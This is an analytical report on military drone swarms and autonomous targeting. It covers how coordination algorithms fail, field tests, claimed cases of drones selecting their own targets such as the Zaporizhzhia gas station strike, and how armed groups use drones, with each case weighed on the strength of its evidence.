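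An auction can produce a poor plan. Suppose drone A is 2 km from a bridge and 3 km from a crossroads, while drone B is 3 km from the bridge and 9 km from the crossroads. If the bridge is auctioned first, A wins it and B has to fly to the crossroads, for a total of 11 km. Sending A to the crossroads and B to the bridge would take 6 km. Also, if messages are lost and two drones cannot exchange bids, both may go to the same place.

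The most important fact for oversight is who put the tasks on the list. If an operator lists three vehicles, a person has selected the targets, and the bidding determines only which drone attacks which vehicle. But the swarm is selecting targets if the drones' detectors can add vehicles to the list without human review, even though the auction software could be the same.

### Why group behaviour is hard to predict and test

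Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out how a group will behave from the rules its members follow. Even the averaging rule can give unexpected results. With *e* at 0.8, two drones that start at 0 and 6 soon settle on 3. If a third drone, also starting at 0, joins the line on the other side of the drone that started at 6, the middle drone's value goes from 6 to −3.6, then 9.8, then −9.0. The swings keep growing because each drone overcorrects for the others' overcorrections. The first two drones still run the same program, and a test of the pair would have found no fault.

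Real drones can also change behaviour abruptly. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a change in ten unarmed drones flown near Bordeaux. Each drone adjusted its course according to the two neighbours that influenced it most, and one setting controlled how strongly it matched their headings. The researchers raised this setting every minute and measured how closely the ten headings agreed.

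At low values the drones stayed loosely together but flew in different directions, and at high values they all flew the same way. Between these was a band in which the group's behaviour fluctuated most and small disturbances had their largest effect. The band lay between 0.05 and 0.075 in simulations, with 100 runs for each value, and between 0.1 and 0.2 outdoors. A value of 0.1 therefore produced a well-aligned group in simulation but put the real drones at the edge of the unstable band. Verdoucq and colleagues blame the difference mainly on their simplified model of how the drones fly.

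When the researchers doubled the simulated group from 10 to 20 drones, they had to roughly double the setting to produce the same alignment, so a test of 10 drones would have poorly predicted how 20 would behave. The drones took about 5 seconds to line up after an increase in the setting but about 15 seconds to loosen again after a decrease, so a supervisor who had timed only the first change would greatly underestimate the second.

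The group was otherwise fairly robust. When the researchers flew another drone at it, it usually regained its order within seconds. The field experiment covered only two days of flying at one site, and the researchers attributed one odd result partly to limited data. A ground station relayed the commands, so the drones were not coordinating entirely on their own. The experiment is good evidence that simulations can wrongly predict where a tipping point lies, but it does not establish how often an armed swarm would behave unexpectedly.

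Developers still rely heavily on simulation. Guy Hennings Haahr of Applied Intuition UK, which leads a British swarm project, said that engineers can run thousands of simulated trials and remove basic faults before using expensive time on a test range, according to Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026). That seems sensible, but the Bordeaux results suggest that developers should also check the final settings outdoors, with as many drones as they intend to use.

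Complete testing of a swarm is impossible. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and if the link between each pair can be either working or broken, there are about 35 trillion combinations. Testers have to choose a sample and hope that it includes the dangerous ones. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* also raises the concern that interactions between separate swarms could cause unpredictable events and escalate a conflict. Neither side could test for this beforehand without access to the other's software.

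A group's rate of target-recognition errors is also hard to predict from one drone's, even when that drone's rate is known precisely. Suppose five drones view the same 980 objects, none of which is a valid target, and each drone wrongly flags 2% of them, or about 20. If the errors are independent and one drone's flag is enough for the whole group, the group wrongly flags about 94 objects. If three of the five have to agree, it wrongly flags fewer than one. But drones running the same detector tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring three to agree may remove very few of those 20 errors.

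### Who chose the targets in combat and in trials

The best-documented combat use is in Ukraine. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the local company Swarmer for about a year, first to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure (quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*). One officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight together, and Swarmer had tested it with 25.

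In a common operation, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian trench for two drones carrying small bombs. Software then determines which one releases its bombs and when. The drones are a full swarm because they divide the work among themselves.

The article is less clear about who selects the target. It says an operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted". If the operator gives that command after seeing what the drones have found, a person has selected the trench, but if it is a standing instruction given beforehand, the drones select whatever matches. The company's chief executive said "You set the target and the drones do the rest", which favours the first reading. The headline of Cherevko's (2025) summary for Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, suggests the second.

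Such attacks still seem to be rare. Robert Tollast wrote in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that swarms had not appeared on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. A hundred missions by one unit is consistent with this, because the war consumes millions of drones. Tollast prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what current technology can do.

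A US test at Camp Blanding, Florida, in January 2026 fits that description. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reported that a leader drone guided three others to inflatable tanks. A defence official did not say whether or how the drones used AI. Army Recognition's *Auterion conducts first U.S. kinetic drone swarm strike controlled by single operator* reported that the operator set the objectives and authorised the use of force, while software handled the formation, collision avoidance and terminal guidance. A person therefore chose the targets, at least in outline.

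In the British test, eight quadcopters flew in south-east Wales on 28 April 2026. Two scouted ahead and the rest tracked objects standing in for an armoured column, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which summarises a report in The Telegraph. An operator then authorised a simulated bombing. The software proposed targets and a person approved them, although the summary says the drones "picked their own targets". It is unclear from the published accounts whether the operator reviewed each target or accepted the whole set, and therefore how much the approval meant. Janes, whose reporter attended, adds that each drone had its own human pilot as a safety requirement. The developers say they would not need these pilots in combat.

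Bloomberg described a demonstration by the American company Auterion in August 2026, in an article that InternetUA's *Bloomberg: Як виглядає рій дронів-убивць зблизька* (2026) carries in Ukrainian. Five drones took off from a Maryland cornfield and flew in a V formation. The operator marked five spots on the lead drone's image of an old British tank and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another with chalk-filled dummy bombs. Because the operator had chosen both the tank and the point each drone would hit, the drones had very little work left to divide among themselves. The article adds that drones with Auterion's technology operate autonomously in Ukraine, but individually.

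The largest reported swarms are described in the least detail. In August 2026 The Times reported that at least six European defence companies had tested systems that let one person control 18 drones, and that US contractors had demonstrated networks of more than 100. The Pentagon was working on a "swarm of swarms" with up to 500. These figures come from a summary by the Russian state outlet Vesti, which does not mention whether the drones had targets or, if so, who chose them. This omission matters because an operator who can launch and direct 100 drones may not be able to supervise 100 attacks.

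### How many of these were swarms

A person assigned the targets in Florida and Maryland, approved the software's proposals in Wales, and probably gave the order to attack in the Ukrainian missions. For the European and US figures, nobody outside the programmes can tell from the summary what a person decided. None of the six cases is clearly a salvo, although some of the larger demonstrations could turn out to be little more than that. The Maryland group arguably doesn't meet the definition of a swarm, because the operator had already divided the task. Companies and armies chose which tests to show, so these cases are not a representative sample.

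The number of drones is a poor guide to how well they coordinate. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded every one of them, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note. By contrast, the 103 small Perdix drones that the US military tested about a decade ago set their own flight paths in real time. Planners asked for each drone's flight plan but had to define a box of airspace instead. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also warn that without access to the algorithms, it can be hard to tell a swarm from a large group of drones that do not cooperate.

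Official descriptions often don't make clear whether drones only detect and report objects or also decide which ones to attack. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes drones "autonomously picking out targets" over the English countryside, which could mean either. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an alleged Ukrainian test in combat in which ten drones cut their link and chose which targets to attack.

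During a June 2026 trial in Swarm Forge, the Pentagon's swarm programme, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, but the human commanders rejected the proposals. According to Bloomberg, a defence official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to find white Toyota pickups in a desert. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that a human commander currently always checks a target the AI has chosen before allowing a strike, but that the technology can already carry out the whole process without one. He called the choice of whether to require this check "a political decision".

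## Cases in which drones reportedly chose their own targets

Since 2020, officials, journalists and drone makers have described several attacks in which a drone may have selected its own target. Readers can assess each case by asking which decisions a person made, which were automated, who is making the claim, what physical evidence exists and what else could explain the attack.

Looking for other explanations matters most, because the evidence commentators usually cite, such as a missing radio link, is weaker than it looks. The table shows how much an investigator could conclude from each kind of finding.

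| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No radio or cable link | Nobody steered the drone at the end | The drone may have flown to coordinates that a person chose |
| A camera and an onboard computer | The drone could process pictures in flight | It may have used them only to navigate, or to follow a target that a pilot had marked |
| Target categories in the software | The drone could recognise certain types of object | This software may have played no part in the attack in question |
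| A record of the drone locking on without a pilot's command | The drone selected that object | The record may be incomplete or forged |

None of the public accounts of the cases below appears to include a lock-on record.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, became famous because of a passage in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The Panel was monitoring the arms embargo on Libya, where the Government of National Accord was fighting forces loyal to commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the Panel, after the government's side went on the offensive in late March 2020, drones hunted down supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops. The Panel attributed these attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons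 "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

In mid-2021, several publications suggested on this basis that robots had hunted people autonomously for the first time, which went further than the Panel had. The Panel's "or" leaves open which weapons attacked which convoys. Even a drone that can attack without a link may have had an operator watching its video and choosing the target. The Panel also did not attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu noted that the Panel had not said for certain that an unsupervised weapon killed anyone.

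Part of the story seems to come from a misreading. In a 2021 analysis for The Verge, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, James Vincent quoted the Panel as writing that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the Panel's text, those words describe losses of the Pantsir S-1, an air defence missile system that Haftar's side used. Vincent's main conclusion, that it is unclear whether any of the attacks took place without a link to an operator, still holds.

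The Panel cited no source for its statement about how the weapons were programmed. The nearest footnotes support the date of the offensive and a claim about jamming, and the annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic. The omission is partly understandable because the Panel's job was to record breaches of the embargo, and delivering the drone was a breach however it found its targets. The common claim that the attack happened in March is also doubtful, because the Panel listed the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began.

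The manufacturer, STM, advertised machine-learning software on the drone for use against targets including vehicles and people. After the UN report, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). STM had a reason to impress buyers and later a reason to reassure critics, so neither statement is strong evidence of whether the drone could strike autonomously.

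Experts disagreed about the passage. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" that machine learning guided the attacks. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had been. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles had been used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn conceded that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not a person is controlling it, so even a clear video of an attack would not have resolved the disagreement.

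Nasu considered the argument over a first death misguided. He thought it more important to ask whether the drone could recognise wounded or surrendering people, since the Panel had described attacks on retreating troops. That is a fair point about what the law requires, but judging how far the technology has spread still requires knowing whether the event happened.

The Panel's list of weapons also includes a Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar signals. If someone launched it at a radar in Libya, it would be a much clearer example of a weapon selecting its own target than the Kargu-2. It received far less attention, probably because a weapon that attacks radars seems less alarming than one that might attack people.

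### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that usually operates as a loitering munition. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said it could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as quoted in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The agency reported that Russia was using the drone around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine.

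*The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that the agency found an operator could also steer the V2U at the time, through its camera over a mobile phone network. Any attack in that period might therefore have had a pilot, even if the drone could work without one.

V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator. This finding is central to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". CSIS relied on open sources and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel, so its evidence about the drone's internal hardware comes from one side of the war.

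A missing modem does not prove that the drone selected targets, because Russia could have removed the modems when jamming made them useless and sent the drones to fixed coordinates. The stronger evidence for CSIS's argument is that Ukrainian specialists also reported an onboard neural network trained to find vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, which a drone that only flew to coordinates would have little use for. Russian engineers may have developed some of the recognition software for scouting, since one version of the V2U carries no warhead and is used for reconnaissance. Still, target selection seems the most likely explanation for an armed V2U that has such software and no communications link.

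CSIS describes the software as responding to contrast, shape and motion, without classifying what an object means. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable for such a drone, because little else looks like them. But both armies also drive ordinary civilian vehicles to and from the front, and the drone would struggle to identify those as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

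The V2U also flies in groups, reportedly of two to about six or seven. Some have distinctive markings painted on their wings, and CSIS suggests that the drones may use their cameras to recognise each other by these markings, which would let the swarm coordinate by observation. When air defences knock one out, the others reportedly take evasive action and then regroup. CSIS acknowledges that it inferred the purpose of the markings and cannot confirm it. The markings could help crews on the ground tell the drones apart, and drones following the same stored route may only appear coordinated.

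According to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection by a group. However, V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered a month or more later still had modems, so these drones may have had them too, and an operator may have redirected them. CSIS also does not explain how anyone knew the planned route. The incident is consistent with autonomous selection but is much weaker evidence for it than the drones recovered in the autumn.

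OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects news stories from September 2025 that mention people injured at a market by V2U attacks. It is unclear whether these drones had a communications link, because September falls between the dates of the drones with modems and those without. The entry also relies on the news stories for the claim at issue, that the drones attacked without human control.

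Flight behaviour alone may not show whether software or a person is steering a drone. The manufacturer of the Lancet, another Russian drone, said it had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which suggested that software had guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. They could also be wrong, but they had a video to examine, whereas the public account of the seven V2Us offers only a description.

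### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology, speaking at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode", and that nobody could control them or see their video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

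If the account is accurate, people chose the area and launched the drones, which then selected everything they struck. That would make it the clearest case here of machines selecting human targets. The people who launched them would have had no way to call off an attack on a wounded soldier, a prisoner or a civilian who had stayed behind.

The physical evidence consists of reports from crews who flew piloted drones over the area afterwards, because the quadcopters sent back no video. Kokhanovskyy described what they found as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". On a busy stretch of front, artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the soldiers before or after the test. No published footage, wreckage or unit record seems to connect them to the ten quadcopters.

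The result also fits poorly with the promise that everything would be dead, since ten drones apparently accounted for at most three targets. Several may have hit the truck, and others may have crashed, found nothing or attacked something that the crews did not recognise as a target. One academic who commented on the report concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people involved was more effective, but one small test cannot establish that either.

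Describing a successful test could help Kokhanovskyy in two ways. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that he is developing a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. For now, that system still requires a person at the last step. But he was admitting, in front of Ukrainian officials, to something that Ukraine's rules prohibit, and a supplier would probably not do that lightly if nothing of the kind had happened. He may have felt there was little risk, however, because some of those officials indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

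Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, adds that Kyiv is unlikely to do so, because Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Its silence is therefore to be expected whether or not the story is true.

The date is also uncertain. "Two years ago" suggests mid-2024, which matches Mako's estimate, but InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the New Scientist article placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in summer and autumn 2023. By mid-2024, Ukrainian troops were defending Chasiv Yar against a Russian assault.

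Kokhanovskyy may have been rounding, with the test taking place nearly three years before he spoke. Alternatively, "counteroffensive" may be a mistranslation. InternetUA's text gives the town's name as if "Chasiv" were the ordinary word for "hours", a mistake typical of machine translation from Russian.

The story would be harder to believe if the test took place in 2023, when both armies were only starting to concentrate on image recognition. By mid-2024, a group of quadcopters that attacked anything resembling a person or vehicle would have been crude but feasible, particularly where crews expected only enemy soldiers. Anyone trying to confirm the test would first need its exact date to compare with unit records and Russian casualty reports.

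### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest evidence comes from a Russian drone attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a large city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. One explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, which drew on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. The drones were Molniyas, cheap Russian fixed-wing drones that had arrived in waves. They carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting a radio signal. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, which process camera images.

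The Ukrainian officials said the data on the computer was not encrypted. Experts found images of the terrain, which the drone could have used to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

Investigators concluded that an operator had set the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and that it was supposed to find its own final target, such as a propane tank, as it approached. It failed to get around a building near the station and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* also describes the drone crashing into a wall before it reached the tanks.

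These findings are consistent with each other. A standard Molniya has simple machine vision, but CSIS found that an operator must first lock it on to a target. The drone then follows a patch of contrast without recognising the type of object. An operator could not lock a drone on to a target if it had no antenna. A list of target categories would also be a clear change from the standard version. The evidence of missing antennas comes from the wreckage and the evidence of radio silence comes from monitoring the drones in flight, so each supports the other.

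It seems unlikely that human pilots were flying the drones. They might have been fibre-optic drones, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions investigators finding a cable or spool, and half a dozen drones with long cables would have been awkward to fly together.

A drone flying to fixed coordinates is harder to rule out. Such a drone could navigate with a camera, a computer and terrain images, send no signals, and hit a building that stood in its way. Only the target categories in the code point clearly to autonomous target selection. The case for it therefore depends heavily on that code, which Ukrainian experts have examined but no outside laboratory appears to have assessed in public.

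It also isn't certain which drone the code came from. Some of the drones exploded, while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Meduza refers to the computer in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could describe several of them, while The Insider mentions computers found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. An intact drone would be easier to read. If the data came from an intact drone, the investigators have good evidence about the type of drone in the attack but must infer that the fatal one ran the same software. That inference is reasonable for drones launched together, but Russia was testing at the time, and testers may load different versions on different aircraft.

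Reporters could check only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two drones, and they photographed an Nvidia module in each. Their article did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it had made the parts but said it did not sell them in Russia, so they probably came through resellers. Its confirmation does not establish what software ran on them. Ukrainian intelligence reported the same kind of module in a new Russian cruise missile in August 2026, so finding one is poor evidence of any particular function.

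The sources also share an interest in Ukraine's allies tightening controls on electronics, and the story of an American-made computer killing civilians supports that case. Outside tests are therefore desirable, but the account does not seem invented. The officials acknowledged that a person had chosen the gas station and that the drone missed it, which makes the story less dramatic. Ukraine had also reported similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before the attack.

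Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both descriptions fit the investigators' account, in which nobody approved the final target. The headline of El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) calls the drone completely guided by AI, but a person chose its destination.

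The drone's targeting in its last seconds is less clear. It may have locked on to a tank and then steered into a building that stood in the way. It may have hit the building before recognising anything, and so before selecting a target. Or it may have mistaken part of the building for a tank. The investigators' account fits the first explanation best, but distinguishing between the three would require a record of the drone's lock-on.

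The drone did not select the three people in any of these versions. The reported target categories included propane tanks, and no account describes the software aiming at a person. The deaths are therefore not evidence that a machine decided to kill someone. The Bakhmut test would be such evidence if it happened as described. The deaths do show how a drone with nobody watching can kill people it did not select as targets. They also resulted from a human decision to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, and who is legally to blame for that is a separate question.

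The drone's freedom of choice was also quite narrow, because an operator had already picked the gas station. If the drone worked as the investigators believe, its software then picked one tank there. A gas station has many separate objects and usually some people, so that choice settled which object would be struck, and by that standard the drone was self-directed. One could also argue that the station was the target and the tank only the aiming point. Even on that view, the software would have made a choice that was left to Auterion's operator in Maryland, who marked a tank and then five spots on it. A drone sent to find any fuel tank in the city would have had much more freedom, using nearly the same software.

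These accounts do not show that the six drones divided tasks among themselves. They may have been a salvo that happened to fly close together, so the evidence does not support describing the attack as the work of an autonomous swarm.

Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. If so, investigators may have a series of attacks to compare. Finding the same categories in the software of several wrecked drones would make chance a less likely explanation. Repeated hits on tanks at different stations would be better evidence than a single miss that the drones selected their own targets.

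### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that the country's armed forces were testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza, which reports his statement, says no deaths from these attacks had been reported by late August.

Fedorov was still defence minister in June, so he was in a position to know. His statement also seems to conflict with Ukraine's official position on autonomous weapons, which makes it more credible than a similar claim about an enemy would be. The two could be consistent if the government does not count a test as fielding a weapon, or if a person still approves the last step.

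Very little else is public. Meduza's summary does not identify the drones or the objects they hit, and it does not give the number of attacks or any limits a person set beforehand, such as a stretch of road or a list of vehicle types. The lack of reported deaths is weak evidence that no one was killed, because Russia controls the area and independent reporters cannot easily visit it. The tests are easy to confuse with Ukraine's wider campaign against traffic in Crimea, in which people still control at least some of the drones.

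### Claims about a new Shahed

The Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov has claimed that Russia is testing a version of the Shahed, called the MS001, that finds targets without coordinates. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes him calling it a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". He said it carries a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. This hardware would allow the drone to process images in flight, but a drone that only assists a human operator might carry it too. Klochkov described the drone's abilities but did not identify a particular attack that someone could investigate.

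If true, the claim would be very important because Russia launches so many Shahed-type drones. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no newer public case with evidence as detailed as that from Zaporizhzhia.

### Grading the evidence

The table below rates the evidence that a drone could select its own targets separately from the evidence that it did so in a particular attack. "Strong" means that independent specialists examined the drone or its data. "Moderate" means that several physical findings agree but come from one side. "Weak" means that the claim rests mainly on somebody's word or on an ambiguous description. No case is rated "strong" on either count.

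| Case | What people decided | What the drone reportedly decided | Main source | Evidence that it could select targets | Evidence that it did so in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | To use it against retreating forces | Possibly which vehicles or people to strike | UN Panel of Experts on Libya | Weak: the maker advertised recognition software, then denied autonomous strikes | Weak: no identified attack or death |
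| V2U, Ukraine, 2025 | Where to send it | Which vehicles or other objects to strike | Ukrainian specialists, through CSIS | Moderate: later drones had recognition software and no link | Weak: the best-described attack came before the drones without modems |
| Test near Bakhmut, probably 2024 | The area and the launch | Everything it struck, including people | Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology | Weak: no drone or software made public | Weak: bodies and a truck that crews found afterwards |
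| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Which gas station to attack | Which object there to strike | Ukrainian investigators | Moderate: no antennas, and target categories in readable code | Moderate that it had no pilot, weak that it had locked on to a tank, none that it selected people |
| Crimea tests, 2026 | Not public | Which targets to strike | Mykhailo Fedorov, former defence minister | Weak, but from someone in a position to know | Weak: no details of any strike |
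| Shahed MS001 | Not public | Which targets to strike | Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian general | Weak: hardware that also suits assisted drones | None: no identified attack |

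## What criminal and insurgent groups fly today

Non-state armed groups, such as cartels, insurgencies and terrorist groups, now attack with drones in many countries. In nearly all of these attacks, a person seems to have steered the drone or chosen where it would hit. Every case so far in which a drone reportedly chose its own target involved government forces.

### The scale of non-state attacks

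Recorded drone strike events rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026). Over the same period, 565 armed groups carried out at least one drone attack.

These figures cover more than terrorism and crime. The 565 groups include militaries, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. The Russia-Ukraine war accounts for about four in five of the strikes since 2018, and the remaining fifth includes attacks by both states and non-state groups in the rest of the world.

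The figures come from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that records violent events worldwide. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) separately counts 469 non-state groups that had used drones in an attack in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Those 469 groups equal 83% of the 565 counted over eight years. If both counts define a group and an attack in the same way, the non-state share over all eight years should be at least as high, because the 469 covers a shorter period. Most groups that attack with drones are therefore non-state, although states launch most of the strikes.

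The number of drone strikes in a country is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Ukraine has had almost half of all strikes since 2018 but only 16.5% of the deaths. Sudan, Myanmar and Syria together account for another 30% of the deaths, and Vision of Humanity notes that drone strikes in civil wars tend to kill more people per event. Governments carried out some of those strikes too.

Researchers can also learn very little about autonomy from the counts. If drones hit five parts of a city in one day, ACLED records five events, and a single event can include many strikes. ACLED sometimes notes the type of drone, but not systematically, so nobody can work out from the totals how many drones had a pilot.

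Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that more than 90% of non-state drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa. Muresan (2026), in *From the Middle East to the Sahel*, attributes the large majority of "global drone incidents" since 2018 to Iran-aligned groups such as the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Given Ukraine's share of all drone strikes, Muresan's claim can only be true of incidents involving non-state groups.

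Latin America has had far fewer attacks, but they have become much more frequent. ACLED recorded about 670 armed-drone events there between 2018 and 21 August 2026, according to Amaya's CNN report, *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*. More than 72% of them have occurred since the start of 2025, or about 24 a month, up from about 2 a month in the previous seven years. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, and some of the drones may have belonged to governments. Human Rights Watch counted 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026 in which security forces in Haiti killed people with drones, and it is unclear whether ACLED's total includes them.

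### What each group flies

Investigators rarely publish analyses of the software in drones used by cartels or insurgents, so analysts mostly have to infer how a drone is controlled from its model. An ordinary commercial quadcopter can hold its position on its own, but a pilot watching its video feed decides where it flies and when it releases anything it carries. It is reasonable to call such a drone remotely piloted unless there is evidence that someone has modified it.

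**Mexican cartels** have attacked with drones for at least five or six years, Paddy Ginn of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime told Amaya. They mostly adapt commercial models to watch police patrols and drop explosives on rivals or security forces. The states with the most reports include Sinaloa, where factions of the local cartel are fighting each other, and Michoacán.

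In September 2026, the experts Amaya consulted knew of no reports of organised crime groups in Latin America using "kamikaze" drones, which fly into their targets. This is weak evidence that no group had them, but it suggests that most attacks in the region still consisted of a pilot hovering a drone over a target and dropping something from it.

The Guardian reported that almost all of Colombia's major armed groups were believed to be using armed drones by 2025, and that drone attacks spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The groups include the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla organisation, and factions that broke with the FARC, a larger guerrilla army, over its peace deal with the government. InSight Crime, which investigates organised crime, found that ELN units were fitting thermal cameras to their drones. These cameras let a pilot watch people at night but do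 not select targets.

InSight Crime also describes coordinated "swarm" attacks by the ELN, but nothing in Amaya's account indicates that the drones exchanged information or divided up tasks. Several pilots attacking at the same time would look much like a swarm from the ground.

**Brazilian gangs** first used drones to carry phones, drugs and other contraband into prisons, a practice recorded since 2014. Video from a police raid in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025 on Comando Vermelho, one of the country's largest criminal organisations, showed a bomb falling towards the security forces. The video does not establish how the drone that dropped it was controlled, but a piloted commercial model is by far the most likely explanation.

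**JNIM**, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, began using drones in 2023. ACLED has documented at least 69 JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since then, according to Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*. The Guardian (2026) reported a higher figure, more than 100 cases of "drone violence" across the Sahel in three years, probably because it used a broader category. According to Muresan, most of the group's drones are commercial quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI.

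**Islamic State affiliates** have used drones less often. ACLED linked the group's West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates mainly in Nigeria and around Lake Chad, to 16 drone incidents. Ten were attacks, and the rest were for scouting or intelligence gathering. The Guardian dates these incidents from 2014 and Muresan from 2024, so one of them has probably misprinted the year. If Muresan is right, ISWAP adopted drones quite quickly, but 16 incidents in twelve years would be very few.

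The evidence is even thinner for the attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, on 29 January 2026. The group's Sahel Province claimed responsibility. *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* (Serwat, 2026) notes that some reports described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades, while others described drones delivering explosives. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) mentions drones only for surveillance. Little can be said about who chose the targets because witnesses and analysts disagree on whether the drones were armed.

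**The Houthis** have much more advanced drones than any of these groups. They fly long-range attack drones, some with jet engines, and launch them in large numbers to overwhelm air defences. Most of them probably fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch, as the basic version of the Iranian Shahed does. But Houthi drones have also hit moving ships in the Red Sea, so at least some must have had a pilot for the final approach, received new coordinates in flight or homed in on the ship by themselves. The Houthis may therefore already have assisted drones, but these strikes do not show that any drone chose which ship to attack.

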